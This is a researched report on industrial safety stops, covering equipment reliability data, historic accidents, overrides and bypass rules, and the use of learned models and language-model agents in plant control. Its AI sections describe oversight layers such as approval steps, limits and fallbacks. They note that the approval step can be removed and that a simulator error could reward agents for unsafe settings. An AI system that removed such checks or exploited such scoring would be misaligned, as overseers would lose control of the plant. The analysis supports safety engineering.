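Someone has to go through the maintenance records to find out how often a stop would have failed. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook written for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, draws on such records from 54 oil and gas facilities, most of them offshore, and seven operating companies. Equipment experts and plant staff read some 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders and classified the failures by hand.

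The table gives their best estimates for five types of sensor, in faults per million hours. A million hours is about 114 years, so a sensor with a rate of 1 would have such a fault about once in that time.

| Sensor | Hidden dangerous faults | Safe faults | Share of dangerous faults that diagnostics find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Pressure | 0.48 | 0.58 | 65% |
| Position switch | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5% |
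| Flow | 1.4 | 2.7 | 65% |
| Level | 1.9 | 4.2 | 70% |

Operators of a plant with 100 level sensors could expect about 1.7 hidden dangerous faults and 3.7 safe faults a year. Some safe faults don't stop production, because a two-out-of-three arrangement tolerates one. The position switch is the only device in the table with more hidden dangerous faults than safe ones. It has almost no diagnostics, so nearly all its dangerous faults stay hidden until a test or an emergency.

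The figure for level sensors is based on 57 hidden dangerous faults in 542 devices over a combined 30 million hours. It is more than twice the figure in the handbook's 2013 edition. Ottermo and colleagues attribute most of the increase to better data and to the difficulty of measuring level in complicated applications, so the sensors didn't necessarily get worse. But a plant that relied on the older figure probably overestimated its protection.

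The solvent tank's high-level trip shows how much this matters. The earlier calculation assumed one hidden fault per million hours for the level sensor, and one for the logic and valve combined. With a yearly test, the probability of failure on demand was 0.0088, just inside safety integrity level 2. With the Norwegian average for the sensor, it becomes:

(1.9 + 1) × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0127

The trip now reaches only level 1. Testing it every nine months would lower the result to 0.0095, back inside level 2. But this result uses an average fault rate, and rates differed widely between sites. One facility had 1.1 hidden faults per million hours and another had 5.3. With yearly tests, those rates would give the tank trip a result between 0.009 and 0.028. The rates also varied with the method of measurement, from 0.7 to 4.1, although the 4.1 is based on only four faults in 24 devices.

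Ottermo and colleagues note that manufacturers' figures often don't match operating experience. Manufacturers tend to leave out faults that arise from installation, commissioning or use. For example, a level sensor that works perfectly on a test bench might misread a tank in which foam covers the liquid, causing the tank to overflow. The manufacturer can reasonably say the sensor isn't broken.

Field data on control logic were scarce, so the handbook's figures for it depend more on manufacturers and expert judgement. An earlier edition, SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), relied mainly on OREDA, a database of oil companies' pooled failure records. The 2021 edition uses OREDA for some subsea equipment and to help estimate what share of failures are dangerous rather than safe. In SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment*, Mathilde Cot of the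 oil company Equinor calls the new data realistic and representative. Equinor knows the equipment well but isn't independent, because it supplied much of the data.

Norway's offshore regulator collects data on safety equipment through a project called RNNP. Ottermo and colleagues used its results from 2003 to 2018, but only for selected equipment such as deluge valves, which release water onto a fire. RNNP mainly records failures found in planned tests. It normally doesn't count a valve that sticks when operators try to close it during everyday operation, so its failure rates may be too low for valves and fire doors. RNNP also groups all gas detectors together and doesn't state the test intervals, which makes its figures hard to use in a calculation for one plant.

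### Faults in the specification

A sensor can work as designed and still fail to protect the plant. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident textbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply that was also used to fight fires. An alarm was supposed to sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The designers had specified a pressure measurement when they wanted to know whether water was available. Testing the alarm by lowering the pressure at the sensor would not have revealed this flaw.

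The best-known figures on such mistakes come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on failures of control systems in general, including protective ones. It analyses 34 incidents and assigns each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage for each cause, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
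|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By this count, 22 of the 34 systems had their main fault before they went into operation. Engineers often cite the 44 percent as if it applied to control systems everywhere, but 34 incidents are too few to support that. Even if HSE had chosen them at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29 and 61 percent. HSE instead used case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the collection probably favours incidents with a clear lesson.

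Choosing a primary cause also takes judgement, because after almost any accident someone can say that a better specification would have required the missing protection. At Buncefield, an investigator could blame the unlocked test lever on the switch's design, its installation or the unclear instructions. The incidents are also old, because HSE has not changed the analysis since the first edition in 1995, although it maintains that the lessons still apply.

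The study is still useful because it covers faults that maintenance records tend to miss. The fire-water alarm would not have led to a work order, since nothing in it needed repair. A plant could have low failure rates for its sensors and valves while one of its stops protected against the wrong thing.

### Deaths and injuries around robots

Records of robot accidents include cases in which a stop was missing, inactive or misunderstood. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Layne searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved.

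In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit or otherwise made contact with the person. Maintenance was under way in at least 24. Seventeen of those descriptions specify the task, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, which people do because production has already stopped. Regina Elsea was doing the same sort of work when the robot at Ajin restarted.

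The share of deaths whose descriptions mention maintenance rose from 8 of 19 in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second. Layne suggests the rise may partly reflect fuller descriptions, since from 2011 the census gave investigators more space to write. He treats the maintenance figure as a minimum for the same reason.

The descriptions mention a robot's cell, cage or light curtain in only about a quarter of the cases, so they can't show how many people died because a protective device failed, how many because someone had switched it off, and how many because there wasn't one. Individual investigations give more detail. Layne describes two cases in which nobody had locked out the machine. In one, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. In the other, a worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine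 started its next cycle.

Deaths stayed fairly steady, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but Layne has no figures for the hours American workers spent near robots, and worldwide installations are a poor substitute.

The total depends on the method used to identify deaths. EHS Today reports that researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research where Layne worked, had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne found, in a period two years shorter. Layne thinks his search probably missed some cases because it relied on certain words appearing in the descriptions.

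CDC (1985) described a recent accident as the first documented robot-related death in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. In the later accident, the CDC concluded that the barrier around the robot was probably worse at preventing deliberate entry than accidental entry. The worker had entered a space where the back of the robot could trap a person against a fixed pole, a danger that neither he nor his colleagues seem to have recognised.

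Deaths are too few to show the usual pattern of injury. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* uses the severe injury reports that American employers send to OSHA. It recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and fingers, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. A stop that reliably detects a whole person may react too late for someone who reaches in with one hand. The study also calls for more detailed reports.

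Better classification of robot injuries would also help. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* reports that investigators in Washington State still look for cases by searching for keywords and asking inspectors. Without a standard code for these injuries, a rise in the count could come from more accidents or from a better list of search terms.

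### Triton

In August 2017, the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia detected a fault and shut down part of the process, bringing the plant to its safe state as a fail-safe design should. Investigators found that intruders had put malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers.

The trip worked, but the intruders had reached the equipment meant to protect the plant if everything else failed. If their software had not caused a fault, they might have been able to disable that protection unnoticed. The plant had also tripped in June, and staff restarted it without discovering the intrusion.

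The usual reliability calculations don't cover an attack like this, because they are based on faults that arise by chance. Three controllers rarely break in the same hour, but an intruder who can disable one may be able to disable all three, and can choose a moment when the plant needs them. That risk can't be estimated from failure rates in past service.

Triton also shows why a plant should be slow to classify an unexplained trip as false. The pressures and temperatures may all have been normal, in which case the operators lost production for no apparent reason, but the cause was more serious than most process upsets.

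### Averted accidents and unseen faults

Successful stops leave less evidence than failed ones. Suppose 500 tanks each need their high-level trip once in ten years, and the trips fail one time in 100. Over those ten years, about 495 stops would succeed and about five tanks would overflow. Each overflow would probably lead to an investigation. The successful stops might appear in the records only as lost production, if at all.

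Counting those 495 stops as averted accidents would also exaggerate the benefit. In some cases, an operator would have closed the valve in time, and in others the liquid would have spilled without catching fire. Estimating how many accidents the stops prevented would require reconstructing what would have happened without them, which few plants do when the valve closed and nothing was damaged.

False stops are much easier to count than hidden faults, which enter the record only when a test, a repair or an accident reveals them. A plant that skips its tests for a year may record fewer hidden faults even as the number in its equipment rises.

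A company that compares its counts of false stops and missed faults may conclude that its stops are too sensitive only because it has found nearly all the false stops but only some of the missed faults. More frequent tests would reveal more of the missed faults, but only the kinds that the tests can detect.

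## Do people use the power to stop, and when do they override an automatic stop?

Maintenance records can show that a valve failed to close, but not that a worker saw a fault and decided not to stop the line. The closest thing to a record of that decision is a count of how often workers pull the stop cord.

### Two thousand pulls and two

*The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report by Schifferes (2007), compared two car plants. Workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes doesn't explain who counted the pulls or how.

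The Georgetown figure is uncertain. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, cites the plant's own virtual tour for an average of 5,000 pulls a day. That is 25,000 over a five-day week, more than 12 times the BBC's number. Miller puts output at 2,000 vehicles a day, so workers pull the cord five times for every two vehicles by the tour's figure, or once for every five by the BBC's.

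The figures may come from different years, or one may cover only part of the plant. The BBC's figure may also count only stops while the tour's counts all pulls, since most pulls at Toyota don't stop the line. In that case, about 8 percent of pulls would have stopped the line, but neither source confirms this. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* describes a 2012 visit to a Toyota plant in Japan where the visitors saw frequent calls and one stop, and warns against treating this as a rate.

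The gap between Toyota and Ford would remain even if these doubts were justified. If the BBC had overstated Georgetown's pulls tenfold and Dearborn made only a fifth as many vehicles as Georgetown, Toyota's workers would still have pulled the cord 20 times as often per vehicle as Ford's. A new plant should also have more problems to report than an established one.

The counts don't show how many defects Ford's workers let pass. Georgetown's workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts or fall behind, and Dearborn's may have called for help in other ways. A falling count isn't necessarily bad either. The process has probably improved if defects found at the end of the line fall too, but if they rise, workers may have stopped reporting problems.

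### Explanations for the gap

Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Ford knew about stop cords, because its River Rouge complex, where it later built the truck plant, had them in 1931. National culture is also a poor explanation, since both workforces were American. Lean Blog's guide in Japan said that speaking up about problems doesn't come naturally there, because people value harmony highly.

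Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), since updated, adds an account from Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books about Toyota. According to Liker, Ford worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years before the plant opened and created team leaders who had no station of their own and could respond to calls. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare the plant's output and quality with those of Kentucky Truck, which built similar trucks without such leaders. Ford would eliminate the role if it didn't prove valuable.

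Liker thinks mistrust was part of the explanation, along with a seniority system that let workers bid for jobs and displace one another. He believes the Dearborn approach would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

A comparison like Ford's can easily make team leaders look too expensive. Lean Blog reported roughly one leader for every eight workers on the visit to Japan, so a line with 800 workers would need about 100. Their wages appear in the budget every week, while the savings come from repairs and warranty claims that never happen. In 2023, the manager of Kentucky Truck said he had stopped production for as long as three days over quality problems, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Ford Ripped for Pickup Quality* (McIntyre, 2023). Team leaders might not have prevented that stop, but a comparison of ordinary weekly output would have left out its cost.

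Team leaders need to be free to help when a worker pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes a 2019 review by an employee of Hino, a truck maker then owned by Toyota. The reviewer wrote that team leaders at a West Virginia plant were normally covering a workstation and "not really available to lead their team". Workers who pull the cord and get no help may hesitate to pull it again.

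The same article, by Mark Graban, draws on about 60 anonymous reviews of three Ford plants. Several of the reviews describe pressure to keep the line moving, but Graban acknowledges that the reviews do not establish anything about how the plants operate. In an April 2026 Lean Blog post, *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?*, he was still asking former workers whether the problem had ever gone away.

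### The personal cost of stopping

Lean Blog argues that a worker who hesitates to stop the line may be acting rationally, because the plant benefits when a defect is caught, but the worker bears the embarrassment or reprimand if the alarm is false.

Suppose a stop costs the plant $500 and an escaped defect costs $10,000. The plant should want its workers to stop the line whenever the chance of a real defect is above 5 percent. The worker's calculation is different. Let *p* be the chance that the defect is real, *R* the personal cost of a false alarm, *B* the personal cost of being blamed for an escaped defect, and *t* the chance that anyone traces the defect back to the worker. If stopping for a real defect costs the worker nothing, it pays the worker to stop the line when:

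*p* × *t* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

If being blamed for a defect is ten times as bad for a worker as raising a false alarm, but only one defect in 50 is traced, the worker has to be over 83 percent sure there is a defect before stopping the line. If supervisors reacted more kindly, so that a false alarm was only a tenth as bad for the worker, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. That is still far above the plant's 5 percent threshold, so supervisors would have to welcome some false alarms rather than just tolerate them.

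People also keep quiet when they expect nothing to happen. Graban thinks workers often stop reporting problems because they reported them before and got no response. These workers need someone to come when they call and to fix the cause afterwards, so a promise not to punish anyone wouldn't help them.

Managers with formal authority over a whole site face the same kind of choice, with much more at stake.

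### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) summarises its findings.

Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent their oil to shore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. The emergency valve on Piper Alpha's branch seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other platforms could flow backwards and out of a broken pipe. That oil fed a fire beneath the high-pressure gas pipelines.

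| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
| 22:20 | The gas pipeline from Tartan ruptures |
| 22:40 | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | A second gas pipeline ruptures |
| 23:00 | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | The gas pipeline to Claymore ruptures |

Managers on both platforms could see the fire. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the first explosion, which cut off communications. Other accounts also cite the cost of a shutdown and managers' reluctance to act without their superiors' approval. These explanations are compatible, because a manager who couldn't reach Piper Alpha had to weigh a sure loss of production against an uncertain benefit to another platform, and may not have realised that his own oil could reach the fire.

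Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil would probably have helped. But they also think the platform was doomed once the first gas pipeline ruptured, which left the other platforms at most 20 minutes to act. Even a prompt shutdown might not have been enough, because the main oil line to shore held about 70,000 tonnes, according to Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Background*, and some of that could still have flowed back.

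A rule requiring each platform to stop exporting oil after five minutes without contact with Piper Alpha could have made the decision easier, because a manager wouldn't have needed to understand the fire or ask permission. The rule would cause a false stop whenever the radio failed, so the platforms would need a second means of communication.

Many of the men on Piper Alpha also waited for instructions. At least 81 were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it fell into the sea. In a statement to Parliament on Cullen's report, the energy secretary said that fewer might have died there if someone had told the men to escape by any means they could (Hansard, 1990).

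### Restarting after a trip

The disaster began when operators tried to keep production going after an automatic stop. At about 21:45, a pump for condensate (liquid separated from the gas) shut down automatically and would not restart. The operators apparently tried to start the standby pump, which was out of service for maintenance.

They knew about the maintenance, but they probably didn't know that a contractor had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a metal plate. The two jobs had separate permits. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, sorted by trade rather than location, so someone looking up the pump might never find the permit for its valve. The inquiry concluded that condensate most likely leaked from the loosely fitted plate and exploded. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate may have been enough to cause the explosion.

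Macleod and Richardson think it was reasonable for the operators to consider using the standby pump, given what they knew. A more cautious operator with the same information might have done the same. Before restarting the pump, someone needed to inspect everything connected to it, or at least find every open permit for that equipment.

### Defeated machine guards

Many guards on factory machines have a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker can defeat the switch with a spare magnet and some tape, making it behave as though the door were still shut.

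In 2006, HVBG, then the umbrella body for Germany's industrial accident insurers, published the best-known survey of this practice. HVBG estimated that people in metalworking firms defeated about 37 percent of protective devices, permanently or some of the time, and attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to defeating them. The estimates come from questionnaires rather than inspections of a random sample of machines, so the 37 percent figure is better evidence that the practice was common than of exactly how common it was.

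The survey found that people often defeated guards to set up machines or clear faults, because those tasks were slow or impossible with the guard working. If opening a door and restarting the machine adds 40 seconds to clearing each jam, 30 jams add 20 minutes to the operator's work in a shift. A manager who asks for the usual output and ignores a taped guard switch is in effect approving the bypass.

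A switch that responds only to its own coded magnet is harder to bypass, but the operator still loses the 20 minutes. Reducing jams would help more, as would a setup mode for running with the door open, like the one the EU's Machinery Regulation describes. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, designers should look for such reasons to defeat the interlock and remove them where possible.

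### Three Mile Island

Operators can also override a protective system because they think it is making things worse, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident and published its report later that year.

The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

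After about two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began adding water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, so they turned off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The level was misleading because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser while the reactor was losing water.

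The leak continued for over two hours before anyone closed a backup valve to stop it, and about half the core melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on during the early stages of the accident.

The operators followed their training, had over 100 alarms to deal with in the first few minutes, and had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the reactor. But the pressure was falling while the level rose, which should have made them doubt that the system had too much water.

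The manufacturer had also received a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators also reduced the emergency cooling too soon. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island.

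### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is the best-known example of people disabling protections before an accident, although doing so contributed less to the accident than early accounts suggested. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet plant were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. For the test, they had disconnected the emergency core cooling system and disabled an automatic trip that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped.

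An international advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency initially blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the operators. Its 1992 report, *INSAG-7*, put much more weight on the reactor's design. The report accepted that disconnecting the emergency cooling hadn't affected the outcome, but criticised the plant for running that way for about 11 hours while the grid controller delayed the test.

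The required reserve of inserted control rods mattered more. The operators had gone below it by withdrawing most of the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. The control system didn't display the reserve conveniently or automatically shut down the reactor when the reserve fell too low, and the operators hadn't been told how important it was for safety.

When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods began to move into the core. Because of their design, they at first increased the reaction at the bottom, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The disabled automatic shutdown would have inserted the same rods, so leaving it on might not have prevented the explosion. Designing the reactor to shut down safely from any state it could reach would have protected the plant better than stricter control of bypasses alone.

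### When an override prevents harm

An automatic stop can also leave a plant without something it needs. On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost all water to its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The reactor had already shut down, but its fuel was still producing heat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated the incident.

The main pumps had stopped, partly because a false signal had cut off the steam that drove one of them. An operator tried to start the backup system early but pressed the wrong buttons, which closed its valves. Both backup pumps then shut down automatically because they were turning too fast. The operator corrected the mistake within about a minute, but some of the valves didn't reopen.

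Staff ran to the equipment, opened the valves by hand and reset the tripped pumps. Another employee started a small electric pump that was out of normal service. They restored the water supply after about 12 minutes, before the core was damaged.

This is good evidence that people sometimes need to override an automatic stop, although the override was necessary partly because of human error. The pump trips prevented damage to the pumps, but leaving the pumps off would have endangered the reactor. The operators had clear evidence that the steam generators needed water, whereas those at Three Mile Island relied on a single misleading level reading.

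Resetting the pumps was an override and not a bypass, because their speed protection stayed on and could have tripped them again.

### Rules for a bypass

Sometimes a plant can't avoid a bypass, for example while it repairs a sensor. IEC 61511 allows a process plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. A workable set of rules has five parts:

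- A named person approves the bypass, and preferably isn't the person under pressure to finish the job.
- The approval expires at a set time, and extending it takes a new decision.
- A light or message shows everyone affected that the protection is off.
- Something else protects people and equipment in the meantime.
- A log records the reason, the start, the end and who approved it.

The time limit and the substitute protection have the most direct effect on risk. The solvent tank's high-level trip, tested yearly, had a probability of failure on demand of 0.0088. If the plant bypassed the trip for two hours a month and kept filling, the tank would be without this protection for 24 hours a year, adding 24 ÷ 8,760, or 0.0027. At the resulting total of 0.0115, the trip would no longer meet safety integrity level 2. The plant avoids this extra risk if it stops filling during the bypass, as the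 tank's specification requires.

The fire pumps on Piper Alpha show the danger of overriding an automatic system without a time limit. The pumps were supposed to start automatically in a fire, but staff switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, because the intake could suck in a diver. This had happened a few years earlier, and the diver survived. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. When the fire started, someone had to reach the pumps to start them, and smoke and flames made that impossible.

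According to Macleod and Richardson, crews on other platforms kept in close contact with divers and switched off the automatic start only when someone was working near an intake. A rule that ended each bypass when the diver moved away would have protected both the divers and the 226 people on board. A log would also have shown that a supposedly temporary measure had become normal. But the log might not have changed anything, because the practice continued despite a recommendation to change it (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990, reporting on Cullen's findings).

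Working pumps might not have saved the platform either. The explosion may have broken the water main, and scale often blocked the spray nozzles. But Macleod and Richardson think that if the system had worked, the water might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent or delay the first rupture.

At Chernobyl, the test programme included disconnecting the emergency cooling, so the plant had written approval and a record. A time limit would have required someone to reconsider when the grid controller delayed the test. But approval offers little protection if the person giving it doesn't understand the hazard, and none of the five rules would have corrected the design of the control rods.

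The rules for planned bypasses are too slow for an emergency. At Davis-Besse, waiting for a signature could have used up the minutes the operators needed. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who trusted the same level reading might have approved the mistake. Operators in an emergency need a condition they can check quickly. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of this type to leave the emergency pumps on until, among other conditions, the reactor's water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. That check would have exposed the error, because the water at Three Mile Island was boiling.

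Bypass rules also don't help when nobody asks for permission, as when someone tapes down the switch on a machine's guard door. The machine's data can reveal some of these cases. If operators clear 30 jams a shift but the controller never registers an open door, someone has probably defeated the switch. The supervisor can then ask the operators what makes the guard so inconvenient.

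## What changes when a learned model makes the decisions?

A learned model can make bad decisions while every sensor, valve and computer in the plant works as designed. Unlike a taped-down switch or a stuck gauge, this kind of fault leaves no physical defect for an inspector to find. Replacing a part won't fix it, and the maintenance records won't show it.

Nobody can list all of a learned model's failures in advance. A model can also drift, meaning its decisions get worse because the plant no longer resembles the data it learned from. Changes to a production process can cause this, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with Australian and other allied agencies.

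Suppose the bottling plant switches to a supplier whose glass is slightly greener, and its inspection model begins to miss half of all defective bottles. At one defect in 1,000, about 18 defective bottles an hour now reach the filler. The test bottles may not reveal the problem, because they are made from the old glass and the model still rejects them. If someone examines 200 accepted bottles a day by hand, they will find a defective one about every ten days. In that time, a plant running 16 hours a day will have filled nearly 2,900 defective bottles. Test bottles made from the new glass would show the fault on the first day, but someone has to realise that the change of supplier makes them necessary.

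### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centre cooling system is an early and well-described case of a learned model controlling industrial equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the system began in 2016 by recommending settings, which operators carried out. The operators learned better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the system act by itself under the operators' supervision.

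The system repeated the following steps every five minutes:

1. The data centre sent readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discarded actions with a low confidence score and any that broke the operators' safety limits, then chose the one that should use the least energy.
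4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

The local check is the most valuable of these protections because it doesn't depend on the neural networks or on the cloud. However, both the local check and the confidence score might fail to stop a harmful action that stays within every limit. For example, switching a pump on or off every five minutes might be acceptable each time, but 144 starts a day would wear it out.

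If the system broke a safety limit, it switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and control then passed gradually to the site's conventional rules to avoid sudden changes.

When the fallback takes over, it has to work from whatever state the model left the plant in. One operator told Gamble and Gao that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. The conventional rules might then have to take over in conditions they had rarely produced. Runtime assurance deals with the same problem by switching to the fallback while it can still recover the plant.

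Google reported that AI control of its cooling systems saved around 30 percent of cooling energy on average, up from 12 percent when autonomous control began nine months earlier. The figure compares the energy used per unit of cooling with the same measure before AI control. It leaves out the energy the servers use, and any other improvement to the cooling equipment would also count as a saving. Running the conventional rules in alternate weeks would give a fairer comparison and regularly show whether they still worked as a fallback.

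### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run a unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Steam then heats the amine so the plant can reuse it. Too little amine or steam can leave poisonous hydrogen sulphide in the product, and too much wastes energy.

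The agents use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. Trial and error on a working gas plant would be dangerous, so Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and then tested their reliability. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, the companies introduced them in three phases, each optimising more of the process. They connected the agents to the production control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply.

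The phases and the safety functions matter because a simulator is never exact. If it assumed that amine absorbs 5 percent more hydrogen sulphide than it really does, the agents could learn to circulate slightly too little amine and would score well for saving steam. Introducing the agents in phases limits how much of the plant depends on such a mistake before engineers notice it. If engineers miss it, the plant has to rely on the existing limits on the product gas.

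The companies' initial figures, released while the project was still undergoing a detailed evaluation, show 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use and around 5 percent less power use. The companies also reported that operators had to intervene less often. That reduces the workload, but it also gives operators less practice at the job they must take over if the agents fail, a loss of skill that CISA warns about.

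### A language model at a particle accelerator

The cooling system and the gas plant's agents adjust a known set of controls. A language model can write a new program for each request, which makes it more flexible but harder to check in advance.

The Advanced Light Source in California sends electrons around a ring to produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption of the beam means at least 30 minutes of lost time. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that takes requests in ordinary English and can change settings on this machine.

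In one example, a user wanted to know whether moving certain magnets changed the size of the beam. The assistant looked up how far the gap in each magnet device had varied over three days, wrote a program to move the devices through that range, ran it and plotted the results. It wrote a complete plan before acting so an operator could inspect the steps. By default it could only read data, and the facility required an operator's approval for every program that would write to the control system.

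Hellert and colleagues say the assistant cut preparation from several hours to a few minutes, a factor of about 100. The gain for the whole job is smaller because the measurement still takes about an hour. If preparation used to take four hours, the total would fall from five hours to just over one. The one experiment they report in detail shows that the arrangement can work, but they don't say how many requests failed or how many plans operators rejected, so its success rate is unclear.

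Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, divides the protection into four layers:

- The language model writes text in an isolated environment and has no direct access to the controls.
- A person approves plans, programs and changes to settings.
- A separate program checks each change against a list of permitted controls, the allowed range of values and a limit on how fast commands may come.
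- Finished programs run in restricted environments behind network barriers.

Limits on a setting's value and rate of change still protect the machine if a tired operator approves a bad program. For example, a bottle washer might run at 70°C with an allowed range of 60 to 80°C. If the control system lets the setting change by no more than half a degree a minute, a faulty model would need at least 20 minutes to reach either limit, and someone may notice the trend in that time. Without the rate limit, the setting could jump to 80°C at once.

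Limits on individual values can miss a harmful combination. Water at 60°C may clean bottles well with strong caustic, and water at 80°C may clean them well with weak caustic, but water at 60°C with weak caustic could leave them dirty. The plant needs a separate rule for that combination.

The approval step is also easier to remove than the other layers. *Osprey* (2025), which describes the software framework behind the assistant, lists human oversight as optional. A facility that relies on approval should control who can change that setting as strictly as it controls a bypass.

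### Language models as controllers in the laboratory

The accelerator assistant prepares a procedure and hands it to ordinary software. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested language models in a harder role, where the model chose each new control setting. They used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan constantly cooling one of them. The model had to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target by setting the power of each.

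They compared the models with a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

| Controller | Average error, real heaters (degrees) | Average error, simulated heaters (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | 1.29 |
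| Two LLaMA models | Not tested | 1.88 and 2.12 |

PID was more accurate in both settings, though Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar. The best language model's error was about a third higher than PID's on the real heaters and three times as high in simulation. The simulation also paused while the models generated an answer, which helped them.

On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so the temperatures had changed by the time the decision arrived. This interfered with later attempts and made them slower.

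The models also made physics mistakes. One model gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter, and another model ignored heat losses. In one comparison, the equations gave a rise of about half a degree over 27 seconds, while the model predicted nearly four degrees. A PID controller avoids such mistakes because it doesn't have to predict the temperature.

In the general design, a cautious controller or a person takes over when no proposal passes the checks. But in the heater test, the system applied the best available proposal after a fixed number of failed attempts. That is harmless with two heaters limited to 0.3 watts each, but in a plant it would let production continue on a proposal that had failed verification.

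The models did better at planning a recovery from a fault. The researchers generated random maps of plant states and asked for a route from a faulty state to a normal one. GPT-4o's first answer was valid in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the map, and every map had a valid answer once a checker could send mistakes back. A conventional search program would find the shortest route every time, so the result supports using a checker more than it supports using the model.

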